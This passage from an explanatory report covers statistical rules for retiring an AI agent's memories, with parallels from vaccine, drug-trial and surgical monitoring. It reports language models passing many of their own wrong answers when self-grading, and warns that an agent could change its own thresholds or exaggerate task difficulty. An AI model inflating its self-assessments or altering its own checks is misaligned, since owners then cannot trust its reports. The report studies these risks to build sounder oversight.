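$s$ and $\ell$ are hard to measure. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that measuring them requires results with known correct labels. Grading the same answers repeatedly with the same prompt shows only how noisy the evaluator is. The labeled set also has to be fairly large. If an evaluator passes 3 of 10 answers known to be wrong, the Wilson interval for $\ell$ runs from 11% to 60%. Estimating a rate of 30% to within 5 points takes about 320 wrong answers. *Who Grades the Grader?* (2026) describes a system that builds its own evaluation metric from a ten-item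 reference set and agreement on unlabeled outputs, then audits the metric on separate labeled items. Ten items may be enough to choose a metric but are far too few to measure its error rates.

A single correction also assumes that the evaluator errs equally often on every memory's tasks. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) argues that a judge's ability to solve tasks limits how well it can evaluate answers to them. If so, the evaluator will make more mistakes on hard tasks, and the agent may need its memories most on those tasks.

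### The same deletion rule with good and bad evaluators

Xiong and colleagues measured how much the evaluator matters to their deletion rule, which can act after only 5 retrievals. They tested it on three agents:

- EHRAgent, the health records agent from the first section, on 2,392 questions.
- AgentDriver, which plans a car's path over the next few seconds, on 2,000 cases.
- An intrusion detection agent, which reads data about network traffic and chooses among 34 types, mostly attacks, on 1,200 cases.

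The strict evaluator compared each result with the known answer, to simulate a careful human reviewer. For the health-records agent, the coarse evaluator was just the agent's own signal that it had finished the task. For the other two agents, it was a language model that judged whether the result was acceptable. The same evaluator decided which results to store and which memories to delete.

The table shows the share of tasks each agent got right. The last column is for a rule that ignores outcomes and deletes memories the agent has rarely or never retrieved in the last few hundred tasks.

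| Agent and evaluator | No deletion | Delete after poor outcomes | Delete if rarely retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, strict | 38.89% | 42.65% | 39.04% |
| Health records, coarse | 31.35% | 32.04% | 30.30% |
| Driving, strict | 50.94% | 51.81% | 50.94% |
| Driving, coarse | 37.04% | 34.02% | 36.39% |
| Intrusion detection, strict | 63.33% | 67.67% | 61.83% |
| Intrusion detection, coarse | 60.67% | 53.08% | 59.58% |

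Deletion based on outcomes raised intrusion detection accuracy by 4.3 points with the strict evaluator but lowered it by 7.6 points with the coarse one. Differences of less than about 3 points could easily be due to chance at these sample sizes. These include the small gains for driving with the strict evaluator and for health records with the coarse one.

When the evaluator was coarse, deleting rarely used memories lowered scores by at most 1.1 points and cut the intrusion agent's store from 1,083 memories to 163. So an owner with a poor evaluator and a storage limit may do better with a rule like this one, which ignores outcomes.

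The intrusion figures also give an estimate of how lenient the coarse evaluator was. The agent started with 100 memories and added every answer that the evaluator passed. Without deletion it ended with 1,083, so the evaluator passed 983 of 1,200 answers, or 82%, although only 61% were right. Even if it passed every right answer, it must have passed at least 54% of the wrong ones. If those mistakes were spread evenly, a memory that always led to a wrong answer would have had a long-run score of at least 0.54, above the rule's threshold of 0.50.

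With deletion, the agent ended with 1,115 memories, so the evaluator must have passed at least 1,015 answers, or 85%. The evaluator's pass rate therefore rose while real accuracy fell to 53%. An owner who looked only at the pass rate would have thought deletion was working.

Most of these experiments used GPT-4o-mini, now an old model. Xiong and colleagues repeated some of the driving tests with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 and saw the same trend, but only with the strict evaluator. Newer models would probably get more answers right and judge them better, so their losses may differ in size. The rule is still in use, and a later system, *RefCon* (2026), uses a rule of the same form.

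### Evaluators that share the agent's blind spots

In *The Blind Curator*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied how a biased evaluator affects skill retirement. They conclude that bias silently stops retirement rather than just adding noise. The formula above shows how this can happen. In their earlier experiments, they retired skills with a success rate of 45% or less after at least 100 trials. If an evaluator passes well over 45% of bad results, even a skill that always fails will almost never meet that condition.

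Error rates that high are realistic. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, had models answer factual questions and then grade their own answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 31% of its wrong answers, GPT-5.4 passed 41% and GPT-5.4-mini passed 54%. (These figures don't rank the models, because the researchers didn't establish the correct answers in the same way for each.)

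The problem was worse on BIRD, a benchmark in which the agent turns questions into database queries. The self-grader passed 90% of right answers and 76% of wrong ones. At those rates, a memory that succeeds 30% of the time would score 0.80, and one that succeeds 70% of the time 0.86. Telling them apart with a 5% chance of error in each direction would take about 480 retrievals, compared with about 15 with an accurate evaluator.

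Wrong grades can also lead to later mistakes. The BIRD agent stored its attempts with their grades and retrieved similar ones for new questions. Its error rate rose by about 4 points for every 10-point increase in the share of retrieved attempts that were wrong but marked as correct. Asadolahi and colleagues calculate that grading errors alone would have made 28% of the trusted attempts wrong. When they also account for the agent copying earlier mistakes, they predict 45%, close to the actual figure of 42%.

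Adding more judges barely improved the match between scores and correctness. In one experiment, other models regraded 300 of Claude Haiku's graded answers, and the researchers lowered the scores of answers that the new graders doubted. Regrading by GPT-5.4 raised the correlation between score and correctness from 0.22 to 0.32, while averaging three GPT-5.4 models of different sizes raised it only to 0.27. Averaging cancels independent errors, but the errors of the two strongest judges had a correlation of 0.69. When the checker looked up outside evidence instead, the correlation between score and correctness rose to 0.81.

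Many tasks have no answer to look up, but there may be other signs of failure. On BIRD, the researchers withdrew trust from an attempt if any of these checks flagged it:

- The query crashed, timed out or gave different results when run twice.
- The query returned nothing although the question called for an answer.
- The query searched for a name that wasn't in the question, which suggests that the agent had copied it from another memory.

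About 90% of the flagged attempts were wrong. With these checks, the agent answered 56.9% of 1,534 questions correctly, compared with 54.0% when it trusted its own grades and 52.4% without memory. The gain is modest and based on only two runs, but the checks did not require known correct answers or extra model calls. They can miss many errors and still help, as long as most of the attempts they flag are wrong.

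An owner can check for inflated scores by planting memories known to be useless. *RoMeRL* (2026) describes a test that replaced 10% of an agent's early memories with blanks that kept only their titles. The agent could still retrieve the blanks, and they could gain credit whenever a task succeeded. With one existing method, MemRL, retrieving a blank even led the agent to write another. If blanks earn scores close to those of real memories, the scores are a poor guide to which memories help. Even an accurate evaluator wouldn't fix this, because it judges only the task, and the credit still goes to whatever the agent retrieved.

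### When the evaluator changes

An evaluator's error rates can also change without notice, for example when a provider updates the model behind it. Suppose healthy memories fail 5% of the time and an update makes a previously accurate evaluator reject a fifth of good results. Every healthy memory's measured failure rate rises to 24%. The CUSUM detector from the last section, which was designed to catch a rise from 5% to 25%, would retire the entire store almost as quickly as if every memory had gone stale.

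*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell a change in the system from a change in its evaluator. The owner sets aside a fixed group of examples, called anchors, that people have already scored. The current evaluator regularly rescores some of them. Because the anchors and their human scores stay the same, any change in the gap between the evaluator's scores and the human scores must come from the evaluator.

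The method runs two betting tests of the kind described earlier, one on new results and one on the anchors. If only the test on new results raises an alarm, the method attributes the problem to the system. If the anchor test raises an alarm first, or within a set period after the other test does, the method attributes the problem to the evaluator.

Li tested this on ratings of assistant responses and of summaries, with 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items per condition. The evaluator was Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the change came after item 300. The method used 200 anchors and rescored one after every fifth item.

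| Change to the evaluator | Assistant responses | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced by Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is slightly more lenient | Detected in 60 of 60 runs | Detected in 50 of 60 runs |
| Same model with a stricter prompt | Evaluator blamed in 110 of 120 runs | Evaluator blamed in 120 of 120 runs |

Detecting the lenient replacement took a median of about 500 items for responses and 555 for summaries. Larger changes were faster to detect. A system that retires memories after a few dozen uses could do a lot of damage before detecting a change that slowly, although a lenient change would delay retirements instead of causing them.

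The number of anchors also matters. With only 50 anchors, and one rescored after every 20 items, the method attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs where only the evaluator of assistant responses had changed. In those runs, the test on new results raised an alarm long before the anchor test had enough evidence.

Li also tried a common alternative, a rolling z-test, which compares recent anchor scores with the original ones after every observation and raises an alarm whenever the difference is significant at the 5% level. For responses, it raised false alarms in 75% of unchanged streams, compared with 3% for the betting test. For summaries, it raised them in 67%. Repeated checks cause the same problem for retirement rules. Here, a false alarm could lead an owner to replace a sound evaluator.

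The method can miss a decline in the system when the evaluator changes at the same time. Half of the runs with the stricter prompt also included a real decline, and Li's rule by design attributes such cases to the evaluator. The owner would have to fix or recalibrate the evaluator before looking for the decline. The anchors also have to stay relevant, because if people's standards change, a growing gap may mean that the human scores are out of date.

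### Deciding before the outcome is known

Some outcomes arrive long after the agent has acted. Suppose an agent uses a memory to file ten insurance claims a day. The insurer rejects bad claims on the same day but takes 30 days to approve good ones. If 70% of the claims are good, after 30 days the log will contain about 90 failures and no successes. Simsek's rule would retire the memory around the fourth day, when the tenth rejection arrives.

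To avoid this, the system should count a claim only once it is old enough for either result to have arrived, even if it has already been rejected. The opposite error is to treat every claim as good until someone complains. An agent that does this will trust bad memories until the complaints arrive.

The wait also adds to the detection delay. A detector that needs 41 outcomes to detect a stale memory would flag this one only after about 341 uses, because the agent makes 300 claims before the first complete outcome arrives.

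While outcomes are pending, the owner can limit the harm by capping the number of uses still awaiting one. If a bad claim costs \$20 and the owner can afford to lose \$1,000, the agent should have at most 50 claims pending. The owner can also postpone decisions that are hard to reverse, such as deletion, and have the agent check the memory's assumptions directly. SkillGuard checks skills' assumptions in this way. When Fan and colleagues ran it on 49 real skills, at least 86% of the changes it reported were real.

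Another option is to watch for indirect signs of trouble. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, studied this for fraud detection, where it can take weeks to learn whether a payment was fraudulent. He lists seven kinds of proxy, or indirect indicator:

- changes in the model's scores
- changes in its inputs
- changes in its confidence
- disagreement between models
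- signals from operations, such as complaints and manual reviews
- the outcomes that arrive early
- approximate labels from other sources

Solozobov tested the first three proxies on 590,540 online transactions, divided into six 30-day periods. He used the first period as a reference and simulated changes in the other five. When the inputs changed, the proxies detected the change in all five periods, whether or not the fraud labels also changed. When only the labels changed, the proxies detected it in none of the periods, although the fraud model had become almost useless by the last one.

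The zero was inevitable because these three proxies are calculated from the model's inputs and outputs, and the simulation changed neither. The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because he disturbed inputs that the system was already monitoring. He also counted a change as detected if the proxy score differed from its value on an undisturbed copy of the same period, and a real owner has no such copy.

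A memory can also become outdated without the agent noticing. Suppose an agent remembers that customers can return goods within 30 days, and the shop shortens this to 14. Customers ask the same questions and the agent answers with the same confidence, so only the outcomes, or the new policy itself, would reveal the mistake.

Solozobov therefore recommends regular checks against true outcomes, at intervals shorter than the longest gap in evidence the owner can tolerate. For a memory, that could mean paying someone to check a random sample of recent uses. If a quarter of the uses now fail, a sample of 11 has a 96% chance of including at least one failure. If only 1% fail, a 95% chance requires a sample of about 300.

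### The rule of three

A memory may have a perfect record and still be unsafe for tasks where a single failure is very costly. If it fails with probability $r$ at each use, independently, the chance of no failures in $n$ uses is $(1-r)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-r) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

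For small $r$, $\ln(1-r)$ is close to $-r$, so

$$r \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a memory has been used $n$ times without a failure, the owner can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about $3/n$, which is called the rule of three. At a rate of $3/n$, the memory would fail three times on average in $n$ uses, and there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

| Uses without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
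|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

(The approximation is poor for very small counts, so the first row uses the exact formula.)

Ten uses without a failure would satisfy many published minimum counts, but they can't rule out a failure rate of one in four. Showing that a memory fails less than once in 1,000 uses takes about 3,000 uses without a failure. An agent that uses the memory ten times a day would need 300 days, and the underlying facts may well change before then.

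SkillGuard, for example, raised no false alarms in 599 cases, so the rule of three puts the upper bound on its false alarm rate at 0.5%. Fan and colleagues report 0.6% because they used the Wilson interval, which is slightly more cautious.

Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 uses with no failures, 4,700 with one and 6,300 with two. The owner can't restart the count after each failure and wait for 3,000 clean uses in a row, because even a memory whose true failure rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 will eventually have such a run, after about 19,000 uses on average. The owner should instead set the number of uses in advance or use a sequential test. Repeated uses on the same task don't count as separate evidence here either.

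Driverless cars need far more evidence because the failures that matter most are rare. In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower than that. Injuries are much more common, so comparing injury crashes can produce useful results after far fewer miles. But this provides only indirect evidence about deaths, since a change that prevents minor crashes may not prevent the worst ones.

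An agent's owner could do something similar by logging near misses, such as wrong payments that a check caught before they went out. These are more common than wrong payments that go through, so the owner would learn about problems sooner. The owner would still learn little from the log about errors the check tends to miss.

### How evaluator error limits claims about rare failures

An evaluator that sometimes misses failures makes a clean record less convincing. If it passes 30% of bad results, an agent needs about 4,300 uses with no recorded failure, instead of 3,000, to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If it passes 76%, as the self-grader on BIRD did, the agent needs 12,500.

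Evaluators can also raise false alarms. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes a company that runs 21 language model evaluators on its AI tools for education. Once real failures had become rare, even a 1% false alarm rate produced more flags than its analysts could usefully review. Suppose a memory fails once in 1,000 uses and the evaluator wrongly flags 1% of good results. In 3,000 uses, the evaluator will flag about 30 good results and at most 3 real failures on average. Even a perfect memory would almost certainly be flagged at least once in that many uses, so a person or a more reliable check has to review each flag.

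The company reduced false alarms by softening its evaluators' prompts, while keeping a set of severe failures that the evaluators should always catch. For some evaluators, it also used a panel of judges that stops as soon as one judge passes the result. This saves money, but a bad result can pass if just one judge is too lenient, so it would be a risky way to show that severe failures almost never happen.

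### What the EU AI Act asks for

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be tested against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined in advance and that suit the system's purpose. It doesn't set a failure rate, a confidence level or a minimum number of tests. The rule would matter to an agent's memory only if the agent were part of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants.

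Article 72 requires providers to keep monitoring high-risk systems after they reach the market, in proportion to the technology and its risks. Solozobov notes that rules like this don't specify what evidence is good enough while the true outcomes are missing. SR 11-7, American guidance for banks, likewise requires them to analyze the outcomes of their models but doesn't define adequate evidence when those outcomes are late.

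To set a testable threshold, a provider would have to choose both a failure rate and a confidence level. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 tests without a failure at 95% confidence, and about 460 at 99%. Without a confidence level, a provider could claim to have met the 1% limit after ten clean tests.

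## How vaccine, drug-trial and surgical monitoring choose their thresholds

Medical researchers have spent decades deciding how much evidence of harm should trigger action. Their experience helps with two questions that earlier sections left open: whether a sequential test still benefits from a minimum count, and who should decide how much each kind of error matters.

### Weekly tests on new vaccines

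The maker of Rotashield, a rotavirus vaccine, withdrew it in 1999 because it could cause a dangerous bowel obstruction. By then, more than 500,000 American infants had received it. Davis (2013) explains in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* that episodes like this made US agencies want to detect harm in close to real time. They added this ability to the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which links vaccination records to later diagnoses. The Datalink now covers more than 12 million people a year at 13 healthcare organizations, according to the Wisconsin State Laboratory of Hygiene (2026).

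Each week, analysts compare the number of vaccinated people who developed a condition with the number they would expect if the vaccine were harmless. They first used Wald's sequential test, which requires them to specify an alternative hypothesis, such as a doubled risk. But they found that two alternatives could lead to opposite conclusions about the same vaccine.

For example, suppose a vaccine raises a risk by 20%, and analysts who expected 100 cases saw 120. If they test for a 20% increase, the log likelihood ratio is +1.9, which slightly favors an increased risk. If they test for a doubling, it is −16.8, which strongly favors no increase, because 120 is much closer to 100 than to 200.

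The biostatistician Martin Kulldorff solved this by letting the data choose the alternative. Let $c$ be the number of cases so far and $\mu$ the number expected from a harmless vaccine. If the vaccine multiplies the risk by $r$, the log likelihood ratio for rare, independent cases is

$$(1-r)\mu + c\ln r.$$

This is largest when $r = c/\mu$, the relative risk actually observed. Substituting that value gives the score used in the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT:

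$$LLR = \mu - c + c\ln\frac{c}{\mu}.$$

The score is zero if there are no more cases than expected. The analysts declare a signal as soon as the score reaches a critical value.

For a 5% error rate, the critical value has to be higher than the 2.996 used earlier, because picking the best-fitting alternative after seeing the data makes a harmless vaccine look worse. The critical value also rises with the planned length of monitoring. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give 3.63 for monitoring that ends at 20 expected cases and 4.32 for monitoring that ends at 1,000. MaxSPRT therefore needs a planned end, which a memory in permanent use doesn't have. The mixture method described earlier, which spreads the initial bet over many alternatives, doesn't need one.

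### Whether a minimum still helps

MaxSPRT can produce a signal from a single case. Suppose monitoring will end at 20 expected cases, and the first case appears when only 0.009 cases were expected so far. The score is then 3.72, above the critical value of 3.63. A harmless vaccine has about a 1% chance of producing a signal this way, about a fifth of the 5% chance of a false signal allowed over the whole monitoring period.

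Kulldorff and Silva examined ruling out such early signals by requiring a minimum number of cases before analysts can declare one. The analysts still monitor from the first dose. The minimum frees up some of the allowed error, so they can lower the critical value. With a minimum of four cases, it falls from 3.63 to 3.18. Suppose four cases have appeared and the analysts expected 0.8. The score is $0.8 - 4 + 4\ln 5 = 3.24$, which is above the lower critical value but below the original one, so the analysts can declare a signal only if they use the minimum.

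Kulldorff and Silva measure time by the cumulative number of cases expected if the vaccine were harmless. The table shows their results for monitoring that ends when that number reaches 20.

| Requirement before a signal | Chance of detecting a doubled risk | Average time to signal: doubled risk | Fourfold risk | Tenfold risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 6.96 | 1.41 | 0.28 |
| At least 3 cases | 93.6% | 6.62 | 1.37 | 0.33 |
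| At least 6 cases | 94.8% | 6.57 | 1.65 | 0.60 |
| At least 10 cases | 95.7% | 6.96 | 2.51 | 1.00 |
| No testing until 3 cases are expected | 95.2% | 7.06 | 3.17 | 3.00 |

Tests that require at least three cases before signaling detect a raised risk sooner than tests with no minimum, except at the tenfold risk, where they are slightly slower. Kulldorff and Silva recommend a minimum of three to six cases, or four if someone wants a single number. They describe the gain in speed as modest, and it depends on lowering the critical value. Some earlier programs required two or three cases without lowering it, which only made their tests more cautious than intended.

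The last row most closely matches the minimum counts in agent memory systems. A minimum number of retrievals delays the start of testing, so the system ignores early results however bad they are. A minimum number of failures avoids this problem because a very bad memory reaches it quickly.

Suppose a healthy memory fails once in 100 uses, so three failures are expected in 300 uses. If a memory fails ten times as often from the start, the test would detect the problem after about 28 uses with no minimum, 33 with a minimum of three failures, and 300 with a minimum of 300 uses. A minimum number of failures can help a sequential test a little, but a minimum number of uses can make it much slower.

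Many tests already need a minimum number of events before they can signal. Kulldorff and Silva give the example of comparing vaccinated people with an equal number of unvaccinated people. The probability that the first four cases are all in the vaccinated group by chance is 1/16, or 6.25%, which is too high for a signal even without repeated testing. In the earlier retirement test for 80% reliable memories, each failure adds 0.916 to the score and the limit is 2.996, so the system already needs at least four failures to retire a memory, and adding a minimum of three would have no effect.

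It could matter for very reliable memories. If a healthy memory fails 1% of the time and a stale one 25%, each failure adds 3.22 to the CUSUM score. With the same limit, the CUSUM would retire a memory at its first failure, so a healthy memory would last only 100 uses on average.

### Nine false signals out of ten

*Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) describes three years of monitoring five vaccines in the Datalink, each for five to seven conditions. The tests produced ten signals. One led to a change in national vaccination policy, and the other nine were spurious.

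The real signal was probably the one Davis describes for a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. Children who received it had about twice the seizure risk of children who received the chickenpox vaccine separately. US health authorities then recommended separate injections for the first dose in young children, unless parents preferred the combined vaccine.

Chance can't easily explain nine false signals. Five vaccines with five to seven conditions each make 25 to 35 vaccine-condition pairs, so if the analysts ran one test per pair with a 5% error rate, they should have expected fewer than two false signals. Yih and colleagues found other causes, including imprecise background rates, changes in how doctors coded diagnoses, errors in medical records and unsuitable comparison groups. The 5% rate covers only sampling error, and it holds only if the expected number of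 cases is right. An agent's owner faces the same problem when the baseline for a memory is an estimate.

A wrong baseline can reverse a result. When Datalink researchers tried their method on historical data, an old whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, although earlier studies had shown the opposite. According to Davis, recorded seizures had risen over time, probably because the health plans were collecting more data. The expected difference appeared once the researchers adjusted for this trend.

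Early results can also be unrepresentative. In *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025) report that the shingles vaccine Shingrix seemed at first to cause a fivefold increase in the risk of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, but the increase didn't last. They note that the first people to get a vaccine may have a higher risk of illness than those who get it later. A new memory's first uses may also be unusual, for instance if the agent is still working on the project that produced it.

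Gandhi and colleagues reviewed 18 vaccine studies that used this kind of monitoring. Fifteen defined their signal threshold in advance, but only six followed up with a more rigorous analysis. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* recommends following a signal with a large cohort study, because early samples are usually too small to control well for confounding.

### Screening with three reports

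Doctors and patients can also report suspected side effects themselves. These reports don't show how many people took a drug without trouble, so analysts can't calculate an expected number of cases. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, compare proportions of reports instead:

$$PRR = \frac{\text{share of the drug's reports that mention the condition}}{\text{share of all drugs' reports that mention it}}.$$

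They required at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts differ from what chance would predict. Suppose liver failure appears in 4 of 100 reports about a new drug and in 1% of reports about all drugs. The ratio is 4 and chi-squared is about 9, so the combination of the drug and liver failure meets all three thresholds.

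Evans and colleagues applied the rule to 15 new drugs in Britain and got 481 signals. Of these, 70% were known side effects, 13% were probably due to the patient's existing disease, and 17%, about 80 signals, needed further evaluation.

A minimum of three cases works here because a signal only adds a combination to a list for experts to review. The rule resembles Simsek's minimum count and value threshold, but nobody withdraws a drug just because it has three reports and a ratio of 2. An agent's owner could use a similarly low minimum to choose memories for review and require much more evidence to delete them.

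Individual reports can also reveal problems before formal monitoring does. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* describes how case reports from Israel and the United States first revealed heart inflammation in some young men after mRNA COVID-19 vaccination. Planned analyses of health records then supported the finding.

### Stopping a drug trial early

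Researchers often analyze a drug trial a few times before it ends, in case the results already justify stopping. Two common rules allow this without raising the error rate much. Both use a z-score, which is the number of standard errors between the observed result and no effect.

The O'Brien–Fleming rule starts out very strict and relaxes as results accumulate. With $K$ equally spaced analyses, the researchers stop at analysis $k$ if the z-score is at least

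$$z_k = C\sqrt{K/k},$$

where $C$ depends on the overall error rate. For five analyses and a 5% error rate, $C$ is 2.04.

The Haybittle–Peto rule uses one strict threshold for all the early analyses, often a z-score of 3.29. If there is no effect, the chance of a score at least that far from zero is 0.1%. The final analysis uses the ordinary 5% threshold of 1.96. With four early analyses, the overall false-positive rate is at most 5.4%.

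To compare these rules with those for agent memory, suppose a system checks a memory after every 10 results, up to 50, and retires it if the memory has failed significantly more than half the time. The table uses the normal approximation to the binomial distribution.

| Results so far | O'Brien–Fleming z-score | Failures needed | Haybittle–Peto z-score | Failures needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.56 | Impossible | 3.29 | Impossible |
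| 20 | 3.23 | 18 | 3.29 | 18 |
| 30 | 2.63 | 23 | 3.29 | 25 |
| 40 | 2.28 | 28 | 3.29 | 31 |
| 50 | 2.04 | 33 | 1.96 | 32 |

The O'Brien–Fleming rule retires the memory at any check where failures outnumber successes by at least 16. Both rules have a built-in minimum count, because neither can retire the memory after only 10 results, even if all 10 are failures.

One reason for this strictness is that repeated analyses create more opportunities for a false positive. Another is that stopping early exaggerates the effect. The US Food and Drug Administration's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft of international guidance, explains that researchers are more likely to stop a trial when the results happen to be extreme. Retiring memories creates the same bias. Suppose a system retires any memory with a success rate below 0.40 after 10 retrievals. If it retires a memory that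 really succeeds half the time, that memory's recorded success rate will average only 26%. An owner who estimated harm from the records of retired memories would therefore overestimate it. The draft also warns that some trials with flexible designs provide less information about safety.

Delay also matters less in a trial than in routine use. Kulldorff and Silva point out that a slow decision during a trial affects only its participants. Once a vaccine is on the market, most of the people at risk are outside the monitoring system, so Kulldorff and Silva consider speed more important than a small sample. A memory is usually in full use while the system judges it, which makes it more like a marketed vaccine. The O'Brien–Fleming rule would be a poor choice for an agent that needs to stop using bad memories quickly.

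### Different thresholds for harm and benefit

The FDA's view is that the threshold of evidence for stopping a trial is usually lower for harm than for benefit, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees*.

For example, researchers might require a z-score of 3.29 to stop a trial early for benefit but only 2.58 to stop it for harm. With the same thresholds and a 50% baseline, an agent would trust a memory with 20 results if at least 18 were successes and suspend it if at least 16 were failures. The robot system from the first section does the opposite, since it can promote a skill after 3 uses but can't hide one until it has been used 10 times.

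Whether an agent should suspend a doubtful memory early depends on how well it works without that memory. When researchers stop a trial for harm, patients can usually return to an established treatment. Similarly, an agent that reasons well without a memory loses little by suspending it early. But if the agent solves few tasks by itself, losing a useful memory could do more harm than keeping a bad one for a while.

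Experts may be able to determine from a single case whether a drug caused a harmful event. FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) gives the examples of agranulocytosis, a severe loss of white blood cells, and Stevens–Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction. But some heart attacks among older patients would happen without the drug, so researchers have to compare groups.

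An agent's failures also vary in how clearly they can be traced to a memory. If an agent sends a payment to an old account number that it copied from a memory, anyone reading the log can see the cause. The owner should suspend that memory immediately, even if its count is below the minimum. A minimum count makes sense for failures that could easily have had another cause, such as a wrong answer to a hard question.

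### Who decides when to stop a trial

A trial's sponsor (the company or institution running it) sets the stopping criteria before the trial starts. The E20 draft requires this in order to control the error rate, but it doesn't recommend particular statistical methods. Its general principles also apply to Bayesian designs, so a trial that uses a prior still needs a planned decision rule.

An independent data monitoring committee often reviews a trial's results as they come in and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The sponsor makes the final decision. The FDA strongly recommends such a committee when participants are at risk of death or serious illness. As of July 2026, its 2024 guidance on these committees was still a draft and had not replaced the 2006 version.

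The data monitoring committee uses judgment as well as the planned threshold. Cytel's *Regulatory Guidance on Patient-Centric DMC Risk-Benefit Assessments* quotes a passage from FDA's existing guidance about a trial in which the evidence of benefit has crossed the stopping threshold, but new safety concerns leave the overall balance of benefit and risk unclear.

The separation of roles in this arrangement is useful to an agent's owner, who can fix the thresholds before looking at the results and have someone other than the agent decide on exceptions. An agent that could change its own thresholds after a bad result might keep memories that the original rule would have retired.

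### Adjusting for difficult operations

A surgeon who takes the hardest cases will lose more patients than an equally skilled surgeon who takes easy ones. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, deal with this by adjusting a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart for each patient's risk. They used data from 6,994 heart operations at a British center between 1992 and 1998, in which 6.6% of patients died within 30 days.

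They first estimated how a patient's risk of death depended on the Parsonnet score, which combines factors such as age, diabetes and kidney function. They used only the first two years of data for this estimate. The predicted risk ranged from 2.5% to 86%.

To detect a doubling of the odds of death, a patient with predicted risk $p$ changes the running score as follows:

- if the patient dies, add $\ln\frac{2}{1+p}$,
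- if the patient survives, subtract $\ln(1+p)$, without letting the score fall below zero.

The death of a patient with a 2.5% risk of dying adds 0.67 to the running score, while survival subtracts 0.02. For a patient with a risk of about 54%, death adds 0.26 and survival subtracts 0.43, so an unexpected death counts more than a likely one. With the alarm level at 4.5, seven straight deaths among the lowest-risk patients would raise an alarm, compared with 18 among the higher-risk patients.

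Steiner and colleagues chose a threshold of 4.5 because it gives an average of one false alarm per 9,600 patients, or about one every nine years at this center. If the odds of death doubled, the chart would take an average of 215 patients to detect it. With the same rate of false alarms, a simpler chart that adds up actual deaths minus predicted deaths would take 485. In *Debate*, Woodall and Steiner recommend the risk-adjusted CUSUM over a widely used chart for tracking surgical results case by case.

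One experienced surgeon's chart raised an alarm near the end of 1994, but the alarm disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the surgeon's riskier patients. Trainee surgeons seemed unusually good until the researchers accounted for their easier cases. Senior surgeons also took over when an operation went badly, and the center then attributed the case to them.

This is very similar to the problem with Simsek's specialist memories, which looked bad because the agent used them only on hard tasks. In that experiment, the base failure rate was 22% on easy tasks and 72% on hard ones. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, and a memory used only on hard tasks fails exactly 72% of the time, as expected. If the system used the 47% average failure rate for every task, the memory's score would rise by 0.114 per use on average and reach 4.5 after about 40 uses. If the system adjusts for difficulty,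 a failure on a hard task adds 0.15 and a success subtracts 0.54, so the score tends to fall by 0.04 per use.

The prediction has to come from information available before the task, and preferably from a source with no stake in the result. Steiner and colleagues note that the Parsonnet score leaves out relevant factors such as how technically difficult a patient's arteries are, because surgeons could exaggerate them to make their own results look better. An agent that rates the difficulty of its own tasks could also exaggerate it, even unintentionally. Where possible, the owner should also estimate the expected failure rate from tasks done without the memory. If a harmful memory was in use on all the hard tasks, a model trained on those results would attribute the memory's harm to the tasks' difficulty.

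### Bristol and Shipman

Two British scandals show how much the choice of comparison can matter. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, too many babies died after heart surgery in the 1980s and 1990s. Harold Shipman, a family doctor, murdered more than 200 patients before his arrest in 1998.

Spiegelhalter (1999) reviewed the available data on Bristol from 1984 to March 1995 for the public inquiry. In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) examined whether a risk-adjusted version of Wald's test could have raised an alarm in the Bristol and Shipman cases. It could have done so for Bristol once the 1991 national register of heart surgery came out, and for Shipman in 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and comparison group.

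That 12-year difference would have meant many more deaths, and a more efficient test couldn't have made up for it, so choosing the right baseline mattered more than fine-tuning the alarm level.

It's also easier to find a known murderer in old records than to monitor every doctor. If a health service monitored 10,000 good doctors, each with a 1% chance of ever causing a false alarm, about 100 of them would face an investigation. As in a large memory store, a higher alarm level would reduce that number but delay the detection of a dangerous doctor.

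### Setting the level for each hospital

Steiner and colleagues say there is no generally accepted false alarm rate for these charts, because the acceptable rate varies so much between uses. Analysts who monitor hospitals usually choose a false alarm rate, simulate a hospital with the expected death rate, and adjust the alarm level until its chart raises false alarms no more often than the chosen rate.

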